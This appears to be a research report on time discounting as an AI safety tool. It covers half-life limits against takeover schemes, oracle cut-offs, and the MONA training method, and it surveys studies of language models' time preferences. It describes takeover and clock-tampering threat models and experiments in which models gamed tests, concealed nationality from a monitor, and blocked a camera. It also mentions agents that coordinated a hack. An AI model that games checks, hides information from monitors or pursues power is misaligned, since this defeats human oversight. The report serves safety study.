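The forum user EulersApprentice quantified this idea in the post *Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, using the example of a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI system that values only the number of paperclips. Suppose it could make a ten-minute phone call that would start a half-year scheme to take over the world. A patient system would make the call, but one whose discounting has a very short half-life would ignore the opportunity and go on making paperclips in the ordinary way.

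The estimate of how short the half-life must be goes as follows:

1. The Earth contains about 6 × 10²⁷ grams of matter. At roughly a gram each, that is enough for about 6 × 10²⁷ paperclips.
2. A system in control of the world could also work undisturbed. EulersApprentice adds a couple of orders of magnitude for this, which brings the gain to about 10³⁰.
3. 10³⁰ is close to 2¹⁰⁰, so after 100 half-lives the whole gain counts as about one paperclip.
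4. If the fastest possible takeover needs more than 100 half-lives, the system does better to make one paperclip now.

This limit is the response window applied to a gain instead of a loss, so a rough estimate of the gain is enough. If the system could convert all 10¹³ stars that Bostrom counts in the Virgo Supercluster, the limit would rise from 100 half-lives to about 154. If making the phone call meant giving up only a thousandth of a paperclip, the limit would rise by ten half-lives.

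A system with a half-life of one second would turn down any takeover that needed more than 100 seconds. A half-life of 1.8 days would be enough to make the half-year scheme unattractive.

EulersApprentice intended this for prototypes. Developers would test a system with a very short half-life, correct whatever went wrong, and lengthen the half-life as they became more confident, until it was similar to a human's.

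A capable system might be expected to remove such a handicap from itself. But if it discounts geometrically, it has no reason to. A more patient version of itself would sacrifice near-term results for later ones, and the near-term results are what the present system values. (A hyperbolic system does have a reason to modify itself, because its plans reverse.)

### An oracle with a cut-off date

If an AI's utility is discounted with a half-life, a large enough reward can always justify a longer wait. A cut-off date, the "fixed lifetime" in the list of discount functions, rules this out. *Can time preferences make AI safe?* proposes one for an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. The oracle's designers believe it gains utility from truthful answers, but from a set date onwards its utility is zero whatever happens.

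The post divides a deception into stages. The oracle needs until time t₁ to think of a scheme. It gives up some utility before a later time t₂ and gains much more afterwards. If the cut-off comes before t₂, the oracle would only lose utility, so it has no reason to begin.

An oracle whose cut-off falls between t₁ and t₂ has time to think of a scheme but not to benefit from it, so it may be willing to describe the scheme in exchange for some utility now. People could then watch for the same scheme in other AI systems. This depends on the oracle valuing truth or on someone checking the description before the cut-off. Otherwise, the oracle could get just as much utility by describing a fake scheme.

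A cut-off protects people better near the end of an AI's run than at the beginning. Suppose an oracle has thirty days to run and could start a scheme that takes twenty days and then produces a thousand times its normal utility every day. If it started on the first day, it would get ten days of that higher utility, but after the tenth day it would no longer have time to finish the scheme and benefit from it. Before switching the oracle on, the designer therefore has to know how long the fastest harmful scheme would take, and that time probably gets shorter as systems become more capable.

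The oracle also needs to know the date. The post suggests special hardware that measures time by a physical process nobody can alter, such as radioactive decay. How much this protection matters depends on whether the utility function refers to the clock or to the real date. If the oracle's utility drops to zero at a certain clock reading, it gains by slowing the clock. If its utility depends on the real date, tampering with the clock would only mislead it about how much time it had left. Someone else could still tamper with the clock, and if this made the oracle believe it had another ten years, it would be as patient as if it really had them.

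### Harm that the agent does not count

A short horizon removes a system's reason to avoid distant harms as well as its reason to pursue distant goals. One objection to the half-life proposal is that the system might throw a brick at you because it wanted to, without caring that the brick would hit your face two seconds later. With a half-life of one second, the injury would still have a quarter of its weight, so the example needs a longer delay. A system with a half-life of one day would accept a loss of a billion units of utility in thirty days in return for one unit today.

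EulersApprentice replied that a brick in the face is better than a system patient enough to take over the world, and that the victim also learns what is wrong with the utility function and has "a lead on how to fix it". This argument is reasonable for a prototype that can do nothing worse than throw bricks, but weaker when the harm is irreversible or takes so long to appear that nobody connects it with the system. If a system released a persistent pollutant to save a few minutes, its designers would not get useful data until years later.

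A better reply is that unintended harm is usually less dangerous than harm a capable system is trying to cause. For example, most ways a system could save a few minutes would not destroy a city. A system that doesn't value next month also has no reason to hide what will happen then, or to stop anyone from preventing it. I think this is right, but it is less reassuring as the system's side effects get larger.

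Designers can make matters worse by giving the system a goal that applies after the cut-off. One suggestion was to have a system maximise the money in a bank account for a day and then maximise the probability of its own shutdown. The critics pointed out that this system does not have a short horizon, because after a day it switches to a second goal that it keeps for ever. The surest way to stay switched off might be to get rid of everyone who could switch it back on. The oracle avoids this problem because its utility is zero after the cut-off in every outcome.

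### Harm within the horizon

A short horizon does not protect against harm that happens within it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days in July 2026. A discounting half-life of one day would not rule out harm on that timescale, because an agent would still wait about ten days for a gain worth 1,000 times what it gives up.

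Shortening the half-life further at first makes a system with good goals worse, because the system starts to use up resources for quick results. It becomes too short-sighted to do much damage only when its horizon is very short. How short the horizon must be depends on how much the system can do in an hour or a minute. Even a few seconds might be too long for an extremely capable system, and a system that valued only the next few seconds would be of little use for most work.

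### Power that grows faster than the discount rate

An impatient system may still seek power if power grows quickly enough. Suppose a system can use its resources to pursue its goal or to acquire more resources, but not both at once. Its resources grow at a constant rate g while it invests them, and it discounts at a constant rate r. The condition for investing is short:

1. If the system uses an amount P of resources on its goal today, it gets P.
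2. If it invests them for a time T, it has P × e^(gT), which counts today as P × e^((g − r)T).
3. Investing is better when g is greater than r, which means that the resources double in less time than the half-life.

For example, a system with a half-life of one day might be able to double the number of computers it controls every twelve hours. After ten days it would have about a million times as many, and their weight would have fallen to about a thousandth, so waiting would have multiplied their value by about a thousand. If the number doubled only every two days, waiting ten days would reduce the value to a thirty-second of what it was. The condition is the same if the system can divide its resources between the two uses.

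Growth always stops eventually, but this helps only if it stops early. In the example, the system ends up a thousand times better off even if it can never control more than a million times as many computers as it started with.

A cut-off date is a weaker safety measure than a half-life, because rewards before the cut-off keep their full weight however late they come. If a system can pursue its goal at a rate proportional to its resources, and those resources grow at rate g, it does best to keep investing in growth until the time left is 1/g, or about 1.44 doubling times. With resources that double every twelve hours and a cut-off in thirty days, it would spend the first 29 days only on gaining power, for as long as the growth lasted. To prevent this, the cut-off would have to be no more than about 17 hours away.

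No discount rate prevents an AI system from gaining lasting power if the same actions also serve its short-term goals. A system that plans only to make as many paperclips as possible in the next few minutes might do so by taking over more factories, which it would still have when the few minutes are over. A series of these plans could give the system a great deal of power, even though each plan covered only a few minutes.

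The designer's best response is to choose a half-life shorter than the fastest doubling time of anything the system could acquire. This is possible for a system that can only buy land or build factories, but much harder for one that can copy its own software.

### Plans that cost nothing to start

The response window has no limit when the system gives up nothing by acting. If it loses nothing by making the phone call that starts a takeover, even a tiny positive weight on the result is enough reason to make the call.

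In practice, almost every plan has some drawback. A phone call takes time that the system could spend on its goal, and it increases the risk that somebody notices. With a half-life of one second, a gain of 10³⁰ in half a year is worth less than 10 to the power of minus four million, so almost any drawback would outweigh it. A real computer might even round the gain to zero. In ordinary 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the discount factor becomes exactly zero after about 1,075 halvings, which for this system takes eighteen minutes.

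A weight of zero makes the system indifferent, so it might still start the scheme by accident, for instance by picking at random between options that score equally. A designer could deal with this by attaching a small penalty to every action, so that doing nothing scores higher than any action that would otherwise tie with it.

### Selection for patience

Even if an impatient system is safe, people may replace it with a patient one because the patient one performs better. This can happen during training without anyone intending it.

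Suppose a developer runs a trading system whose reward counts only one day's profit, and starts a new copy every morning with the same account. Each copy can spend one unit to set up a trade that earns the next day's copy three. No copy increases its own reward by doing so. But over a hundred days, a policy of always setting up the trade earns an average of 1.97 units a day, and a policy of never doing it earns nothing. If the developer runs each policy for a hundred days and keeps the one with the higher average daily profit, they will select the policy that gives up profit today for more profit tomorrow, even though the reward counts only one day.

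Training of this kind selects whichever behaviour scores best, even if it makes no sense from the point of view of a single day. It can therefore produce copies that leave profit for the next day's copy, although a copy that works out what is best for itself could take what yesterday's copy left and leave nothing for tomorrow's. A developer can avoid this problem by testing each copy in a fresh account, so that no copy benefits from what earlier ones did. This is hard to arrange when the system learns from real markets or real users.

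Patient agents also tend to outlast impatient ones and end up with most of the resources they compete for. In a standard economic model with logarithmic utility, each agent spends a share of its wealth every year equal to its discount rate. If investments return 5% a year, an agent that discounts at 1% gets richer by 4% a year, while one that discounts at 7% gets poorer by 2%. After a century, the patient agent is about 400 times as rich as the impatient one if they started with equal wealth.

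Some people argue for building impatient machines because, if AI systems spend what they earn and people save, the systems will always need something that people can offer. The reply is that a machine much more powerful than people would not need to trade with them, whatever its discount rate. I find the argument more convincing for systems of roughly human ability. Even then, it works only if every developer builds impatient systems, and a developer who built a patient one would have the more useful product.

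### What a short horizon gives up

A system that doesn't care about the long run will not take over for the sake of long-term gains, but it will not protect people from slow dangers either. The response window shows how closely these two effects are linked. The table compares the longest takeover the system would consider worth starting for a gain of 10³⁰ with the most distant threat it would prevent if the expected loss were 1,000 times the cost of prevention.

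| Half-life | Longest takeover worth starting | Most distant threat worth preventing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 hour | 4 days | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 100 days | 10 days |
| 1 year | 100 years | 10 years |

The second figure is always a tenth of the first, because 1,000 is the tenth root of 10³⁰. If a takeover would need half a year, a system impatient enough to reject it will ignore any threat of this size that is more than 18 days away. Such a system would be no help with a flood in 2100 and wouldn't do much to stop another developer from building a dangerous system next year.

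A ceiling on utility improves the terms. Suppose the system gains nothing from having more than ten paperclips, and starting a takeover costs it one. The takeover is then worth at most ten times its cost, so the limit falls from 100 half-lives to 3.3. A half-life of 55 days would now be enough to rule out the half-year scheme, instead of 1.8 days. The system could look thirty times further ahead in its ordinary work, although the ceiling would also limit how much any disaster mattered to it. (These calculations, like those on growing power, are original to this report.)

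Another option is to keep the system short-sighted and have people supply the foresight. If a judge could accurately score each action by all its long-term effects, a system that cared only about its next score would act for the long term. No such judge exists, but people can estimate whether a proposed action is a good idea, and a system could learn from these estimates.

### Approval in place of foresight

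*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, turns this idea into a training method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method targets reward hacking, where a system gets a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. It is aimed particularly at multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two actions that achieve little separately, such as disabling a sensor and then doing what the sensor would have detected.

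Because ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for later rewards, the system can learn that disabling the sensor pays, even if nobody understands why its score has gone up. MONA changes what each action gets credit for:

1. The system takes an action and receives the immediate reward for it, if there is one.
2. An overseer estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task and adds this estimate as a second reward, called approval.
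3. Training strengthens or weakens the action according to the sum of these two rewards. Nothing that happens at later steps affects it.

Training a system to maximise only its immediate reward and the overseer's approval of its current action is the same as setting the discount factor to zero. The overseer must judge each action before seeing its results, because otherwise the results of a successful hack would count in the action's favour. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has an incentive to influence its present reward and approval, but not later ones. It may still learn to deceive the overseer about its current action.

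An overseer can still teach a system with a short time horizon to act against slow threats, for example by approving the first survey for a sea wall, much as the grader marked down drafts that neglected the year 2100. How far ahead the system acts then depends on how far ahead the overseer can anticipate threats.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks.

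In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored whether they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers, because Gemini was already too good at such problems to improve. They think this instruction affected the learning in subtle ways.

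The second task was to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then to accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. The ordinarily trained model exceeded this by learning to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones, and a monitor that looked for references to nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

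The researchers once mistakenly rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, and it still hid the information in its tone. The monitor therefore did not cause the concealment. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, so the agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent did the task as intended. With longer horizons, it blocked the camera more often. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but within a range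 of horizons it still usually succeeded without cheating.

MONA also corrected an agent that already cheated. The researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned this behavior in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. This suggests that MONA does more than keep the agent from discovering the cheat.

The protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used its score as the approval. The model soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to this copy. A fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive because neither method produced the collusion the researchers wanted to study.

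### The cost in performance and safety

MONA gives up strategies that the overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder until they saw how the game developed. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA system would have struggled to learn that move. They prove that such a system can do at least as well as an expert if the overseer's approval correctly reflects how well that expert would do after each action, so it isn't limited to imitation. But if only the AI system can foresee a slow threat, approval will not teach it to act unless it can explain the danger to the overseer. Letting it explain also gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer of something false.

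The method doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, just as a short time horizon doesn't prevent harm that occurs within it. In the programming task, a model could write the expected test answers into its program. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough for an overseer to judge, but nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system.

An agent with a longer horizon is not always more effective, and one with a shorter horizon is not always safer. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. A short-horizon agent can also set up a long scheme by accident if the first steps pay off immediately. They consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such schemes. The same reply helped defend the half-life proposal against the objection about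 uncounted harm.

Short-sighted training does not guarantee a short-sighted system. A language model trained to predict one word at a time still learns to write coherent paragraphs, which probably requires some planning ahead. MONA removes one reason training might produce multi-step cheating, but a system could acquire long-term goals in some other way and cheat to achieve them. The half-life proposal does not address this difficulty because it assumes that the designer can write down the system's utility function.

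In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time. They thought that better monitoring would catch most reward hacking before it did serious harm, and that MONA's benefits didn't justify the loss of performance. They expected this to change when systems could hide what they were doing or prevent people from correcting them.

### Learned approval

The approval in the grid experiments came from a calculation of the ideal behaviour, which no real overseer would have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced it with approval from a simple learned model. The model estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and subtracted the probability that it belonged to the cheat.

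| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that the DeepMind team released, so they are not an independent replication. The third comes from a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. With so little training, the agent failed at the task most of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might teach it to do the task properly or to block the camera.

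## Discounting measured in trained AI systems

Researchers can study how an AI system weighs the future either by giving an agent a discount function and observing what it does, or by asking a finished system to choose between earlier and later rewards. Agents with a built-in discount function mostly behave as the theory predicts. Studies of language models, which have no explicit discount function, have produced conflicting results, mostly about money.

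### Agents with a built-in discount function

Lamont and colleagues' planning agent waited for a large reward only when its discount factor was high enough. In 2017 they ran the same agent with hyperbolic and power discounting, and it again behaved as the theory predicts, provided that they chose suitable settings for its search. The agent did not learn how to discount, so this result tests only the mathematics and the software.

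In 2019, Fedus and colleagues built a hyperbolic agent that could learn. They used the fact behind Sozou's derivation, that a hyperbola is an average of many geometric curves. Their agent learned a separate estimate of future reward for each of several discount factors, then combined these into one roughly hyperbolic estimate and acted on it. In a small test world with an unknown risk of death, the combined estimate was more accurate than an estimate with a single discount factor.

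They then compared the agent with Rainbow, a strong agent that discounts geometrically, on 19 Atari games. The hyperbolic agent did better on most of them. To find out why, they built a third agent that learned the same estimates but chose its moves using only one of them, with geometric discounting. It did nearly as well as the hyperbolic agent. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, and the games gave little evidence that hyperbolic weights lead to better decisions.

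### The discount factor in language-model training

A language model writes in tokens (short pieces of text), and reinforcement learning usually treats each token as one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end of a 10,000-token answer would have about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of its full weight at the first token, so the model would learn almost nothing about how to begin. Developers therefore usually set the discount factor to 1, meaning no discounting.

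The training method for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, has no discount factor. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each finished answer. Every token in an answer gets the same credit, based on how far the answer's score is above or below the group's average. Many other developers have adopted this method. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish such settings for their largest models, so it is less certain what they do.

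Some developers reintroduce discounting to make agents finish tasks sooner. Moonshot AI trained Kimi-Researcher, a 2025 agent that answers questions by searching the web, with a discount factor below 1, so that early actions earned more credit when the agent reached a correct answer in fewer steps. This discounting does not train the agent to weigh the year 2100 against next year in any particular way.

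An undiscounted task that ends when a grader scores it works like a fixed lifetime, so training current language models on such tasks doesn't by itself make the formal results about agents with low discount factors apply to them. If a language model prefers earlier outcomes in the world, it probably learned this from its training text or from the people and programs that graded its answers.

### Looking for a discount curve

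Researchers who look for a discount function in a language model usually borrow a questionnaire from psychology or economics. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They turned the answers into a curve as follows:

1. For each delay, they recorded how often a model chose the later sum at each size, and fitted a smooth curve to these choices.
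2. The curve gave the sum at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. Suppose this is $2,000 for a delay of one year.
3. Dividing $1,000 by that sum gives the weight of money a year away, which is 0.5 in this example.
4. They fitted a geometric and a hyperbolic discount function to the weights at all the delays and compared the average errors.

A hyperbolic curve closely fitted the discounting of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, while a geometric curve fitted it poorly. Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the geometric curve worse. Mazeika and colleagues call this "highly significant" because they take it to imply that larger models "place considerable weight on future value".

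The shape of the curve doesn't support that conclusion without the value of k. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 a year gives money five years away a weight of 0.17. A geometric agent with a ten-year half-life gives it 0.71, and gives later money more weight than the hyperbolic agent does for delays of up to about 59 years. A hyperbolic model could therefore be very impatient over the five years the experiment covered.

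Mazeika and colleagues also excluded models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend they found describes only models that discount in an orderly way.

### Models without an orderly preference

Other experiments suggest that many models don't. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller sum sooner and a larger one later, with amounts between $6 and $85 and delays of up to 180 days. They tested versions of three open model families (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3), some both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

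One study estimated how a model's chance of choosing the later sum depended on the delay and on the extra money offered for waiting. An agent that discounts at all should require more money for a longer wait, but most of the models did not show this pattern. Qwen3-4B required less extra money the longer it had to wait. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved most like a discounting agent, although it discounted only weakly over short delays, and switching its thinking on or off changed how much extra money it required.

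Thinking improved the same models' consistency in other respects. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, and they judged simple gambles more accurately. So poor reasoning in general is not a full explanation for their answers about time. (The analysis assumed that delay has a steady effect on the choice, so it can't show whether Qwen3-8B's discounting is geometric or hyperbolic.)

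Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, found similar disorder with a much simpler task. They gave 12 models from six companies a list of eight choices between a payment in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. The earlier payment fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list, and each model had to name the first choice at which it would switch to the later payment.

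Grok 3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave answers so scattered that Mazyaki and colleagues compare the models to random number generators. In the other experiment, however, GPT-4o's choices fitted a hyperbola well.

The researchers also told the models to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and measured the change in the discount factor implied by their answers. The largest possible change was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok 3 mini, both reasoning models, came near it. These two models also became more patient when told to play a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine living through a disaster. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. None of the 12 models changed its answers in a consistent way when told it was a person in Iran, the United States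 or Europe.

### How patient the models are

Where models do give usable answers, they often seem more patient than people. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard 27-question test that psychologists give to people, with delays of up to about six months. The models' values of k were below 0.005 a day, a third to an eighth of the roughly 0.013 for a human comparison group. A reward loses half its weight after 77 days at the human rate, and after about 600 days at an eighth of that rate.

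Step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) favour immediate rewards more strongly, but had the opposite effect on one with 8 billion. A developer who measured one of these models could not safely assume that the other would behave the same way, or that either would keep its preference when reasoning step by step.

Patience of 600 days is still much less than anyone would want from a system that plans flood defences, and the shorter questionnaires can't measure patience close to what such a system would need. In the task with eight choices, the most patient answer for a model that discounts at all is to switch at the second question, where it turns down 19 cents in one week for 20 cents in four weeks. Any agent with a half-life longer than about nine months would do this, so the task can't distinguish a half-life of ten months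 from one of a century.

### Reading a deadline

A model may also neglect a later outcome because it has misunderstood the problem. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this with 960 prompts about an investment that paid either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Some prompts gave a date by which the money had to be useful. If that date was one to five years away, only the six-month option could pay in time, so the right choice did not depend on how much the model discounted later rewards.

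Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model studied most closely, chose the option whose reward would arrive after the deadline in 47% to 53% of cases. Its choice depended on which option came first in the prompt, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Without a deadline, the model kept its preference when the researchers swapped the order.

The test was also run on 29 other models. Only advanced commercial models, including GPT-5.4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models reached that accuracy with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons.

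This matters for slow threats because preparations with long lead times must start by a certain date. A system that recommends starting a sea wall twenty years before a flood, when the wall takes thirty years to build, might discount the future heavily or might have failed to compare two dates. We could not tell which from the recommendation alone. The best models' results are encouraging, but the test requires only one comparison, and preparing for a real flood would require many.

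### A time preference inside the network

Questionnaires treat a model as a closed box. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for the parts that determine its choices between earlier and later outcomes. A network of this kind processes text in a series of layers. The researchers used two main types of evidence:

- They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activity in one layer whether the model favoured the short or the long term. The best probe was right 99.2% of the time, at layer 26.
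- They copied activity from one run of the model into another run with a different prompt, and checked whether this changed the choice. If it did, that activity helped to cause the choice.

According to four methods of these types, the preference depends on layers 17 to 35, the upper half of the network. In the same layers, the model's internal activity was ordered by time horizon, from seconds to centuries. The model therefore has information that distinguishes next week from the next century, but this doesn't show that it gives the next century any particular weight.

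The researchers then changed the preference by adding a fixed pattern of activity at one layer. At layer 22, this multiplied the model's odds of favouring a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. For a typical prompt, that would raise the chance from about 54% to 80%. The model's longer answers also shifted from advice about urgent problems to advice about strategy. Adding the pattern slightly more strongly made the model's writing worse.

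This is better evidence of a real preference than a questionnaire alone, because the same intervention affected both forced choices and free writing. But the region isn't devoted to time, since probes on the same layers also predicted how reliable a chain of reasoning was with about 95% accuracy. The paper describes the evidence for steering as suggestive and examines only one small model in depth.

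### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in so many ways that their results can't be compared directly.

| Study | Choice | Longest delay | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | $1,000 now, or $500 to $30,000 later | 5 years | Hyperbolic fit improves in more capable models |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | 13 to 20 cents in a week, or 20 cents later | 4 weeks | Two of 12 models respond well to instructions about patience |
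| Tak and colleagues | $6 to $80 sooner, or $7 to $85 later | 180 days | Most models show no orderly discounting |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues | $20,000 in 6 months, or $100,000 to $500,000 later | 10 years | Many models fail to take account of a deadline |

The method of analysis probably explains part of the disagreement about GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues asked about one pair of options at a time and combined many answers, which can produce a smooth curve even if individual answers are erratic. Mazyaki and colleagues asked for a single number that summarised eight choices, so any error in that number directly affected the result. A smooth average helps predict what a model will do over thousands of decisions, but it is less useful for predicting a single decision about a sea wall.

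The stakes and delays differ too. An extra cent for waiting three weeks is a 5% return, which is very high at an annual rate, but a model might reasonably ignore a gain of one cent. People discount large sums less heavily than small ones, and a model that has learned from people may do the same.

Money also has an opportunity cost, so at 5% interest even a perfectly patient investor would take $1,000 now over $1,200 in five years. A model trained on text about finance may make the same calculation. When Mazyaki and colleagues asked the models to explain their choices, only Grok explicitly used a discount rate, but the others may have learned the same idea. A discount curve measured with money therefore mixes time preference with interest, inflation and the risk of not being paid. These results don't show how a model would weigh a death in 2126, which no investment can undo.

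### Models that imitate people

Perhaps the most serious problem is that a model may be predicting what a person would say. In one exchange that Mazyaki and colleagues reprint, a DeepSeek model switched at question 7, then at question 5 when given the same task again. The first answer implies a half-life of six or seven weeks, and the second implies nine to thirteen weeks. When asked how it knew what it preferred, the model replied that it had no use for money and had simulated a likely human response. It also referred to research showing that people discount hyperbolically. A Qwen model gave a similar explanation for switching at question 5 and then at question 4.

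A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, since it may be a plausible story produced afterwards. But if the account is roughly right, there is another explanation for the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found. Larger models encode more information about human behaviour and psychology experiments. This alone could make their answers fit a hyperbolic curve more closely, whether or not they gave the future any weight when they acted.

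A simple check would be to ask the model each question twice, once about what most people would choose and once about what it recommends. If the two discount curves were the same, the model's predictions of what people choose would be a good explanation for its recommendations.

Even a model's sincere answers to a questionnaire may not match its choices in other situations. Mazeika and colleagues compared models' forced choices with their answers to open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. In the open questions, the largest models named the option they had rated highest in the forced choices just over 60% of the time. This is much better than chance when there are many options, but a model could still easily express one attitude to the future and act on another.

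### From five years to a century

Even if a model's choices fit a hyperbola and reflect what it values, we can't infer from them how much weight it gives to an event a hundred years away, because very different discount functions can agree over five years.

The table compares a hyperbola with a mixture of two geometric functions. In the mixture, 46% of the initial weight has a half-life of 3.4 years and 54% has a half-life of 5.5 months.

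| Delay | Hyperbolic, k = 1 a year | Mixture of two half-lives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 years | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 years | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 30 years | 0.032 | 0.0010 |
| 100 years | 0.0099 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Over the first five years, the two never differ by more than 0.01, which is probably too little to detect in a language model's answers. At a hundred years, the hyperbola gives about 15 million times as much weight as the mixture. A researcher who measured delays of up to 60 months and found an excellent hyperbolic fit could not tell which agent they had. (I chose the numbers in the mixture to match the hyperbola, and many other mixtures would do as well.)

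The lower discount rates that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report have the same problem. If a reward loses half its weight in 600 days, an event a century away has a weight of about 1/60 under hyperbolic discounting and about 10⁻¹⁸ under geometric discounting. It is fair to call such a model several times more patient than a human for delays of a few months, but the reported rate doesn't determine how much weight the model would give to a flood in 2126.

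A single discount curve also may not extend that far. Training data contains many examples of people choosing between money now and money next year, but hardly any of people being paid after a century. A model's answers about distant disasters may depend more on text about climate change or future generations. A model could therefore discount future money steeply and still give a death in 2126 the same weight as a death today.

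### Slow threats and distant people

No published experiment appears to have tested how language models choose between preventing a fast disaster and a slow one, or between helping people who live soon and people who live centuries from now. The studies above deal with gains, which people often discount more than losses.

The closest result on distance comes from another part of *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues used forced choices to estimate how models trade off lives in different countries. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued about ten lives in the United States as much as one in Japan. This is disturbing if it reflects how the model would act, but it doesn't look like discounting for distance. A language model has no obvious location, and GPT-4o gave less weight to lives in the country where it was developed.

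Researchers could fill the gap by adapting the same method, with deaths in place of dollars. A model would have enough money to prevent only one of two disasters. The first would kill 1,000 people in one year. The second would come later, and researchers would vary its death toll until the model was equally likely to prevent either disaster. The table shows how many later deaths would offset the first disaster under three discount functions.

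| Second disaster | No discounting | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 a year | Geometric, half-life of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 10 years | 1,000 | 1,820 | 1,870 |
| In 100 years | 1,000 | 10,000 | 955,000 |
| In 1,000 years | 1,000 | 91,800 | about 10³³ |

A ten-year delay would hardly distinguish the last two, but a hundred-year delay would separate all three. The prompt would have to specify that both disasters are certain unless the model acts, that nobody else will prevent the second one, and that the money can't be invested in the meantime. Otherwise a model with no time preference could have good reasons to wait. Researchers could also test for bounded concern by varying the number of deaths while keeping the date fixed.

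The same design could vary distance instead of delay. The model would choose between helping people in its user's city and helping people on another continent, with both disasters due on the same day. Time discounting could not then explain a preference for the nearer group.

Researchers could test a model's actions as well as its answers to questions by putting it in charge of a simulated city's budget for eighty years. Small emergencies would occur every year, and the city would flood at the end unless, by year fifty, it had started building a sea wall that takes thirty years to finish. A model that kept spending everything on the emergencies might be discounting the flood, but it might also have lost track of the deadline, so the researchers would need to ask it at intervals when work on the wall had to begin. If it gave the right year and still didn't start in time, that would be fairly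 good evidence that it was discounting the flood.

With an open model, researchers could also add the pattern of activity that made Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 favour the long term. If this led the model to start the flood wall earlier, its choices about money and its response to slow threats would probably share a cause. If it changed only the choices about money, questionnaires about money would poorly predict how a model will respond to a flood threat.
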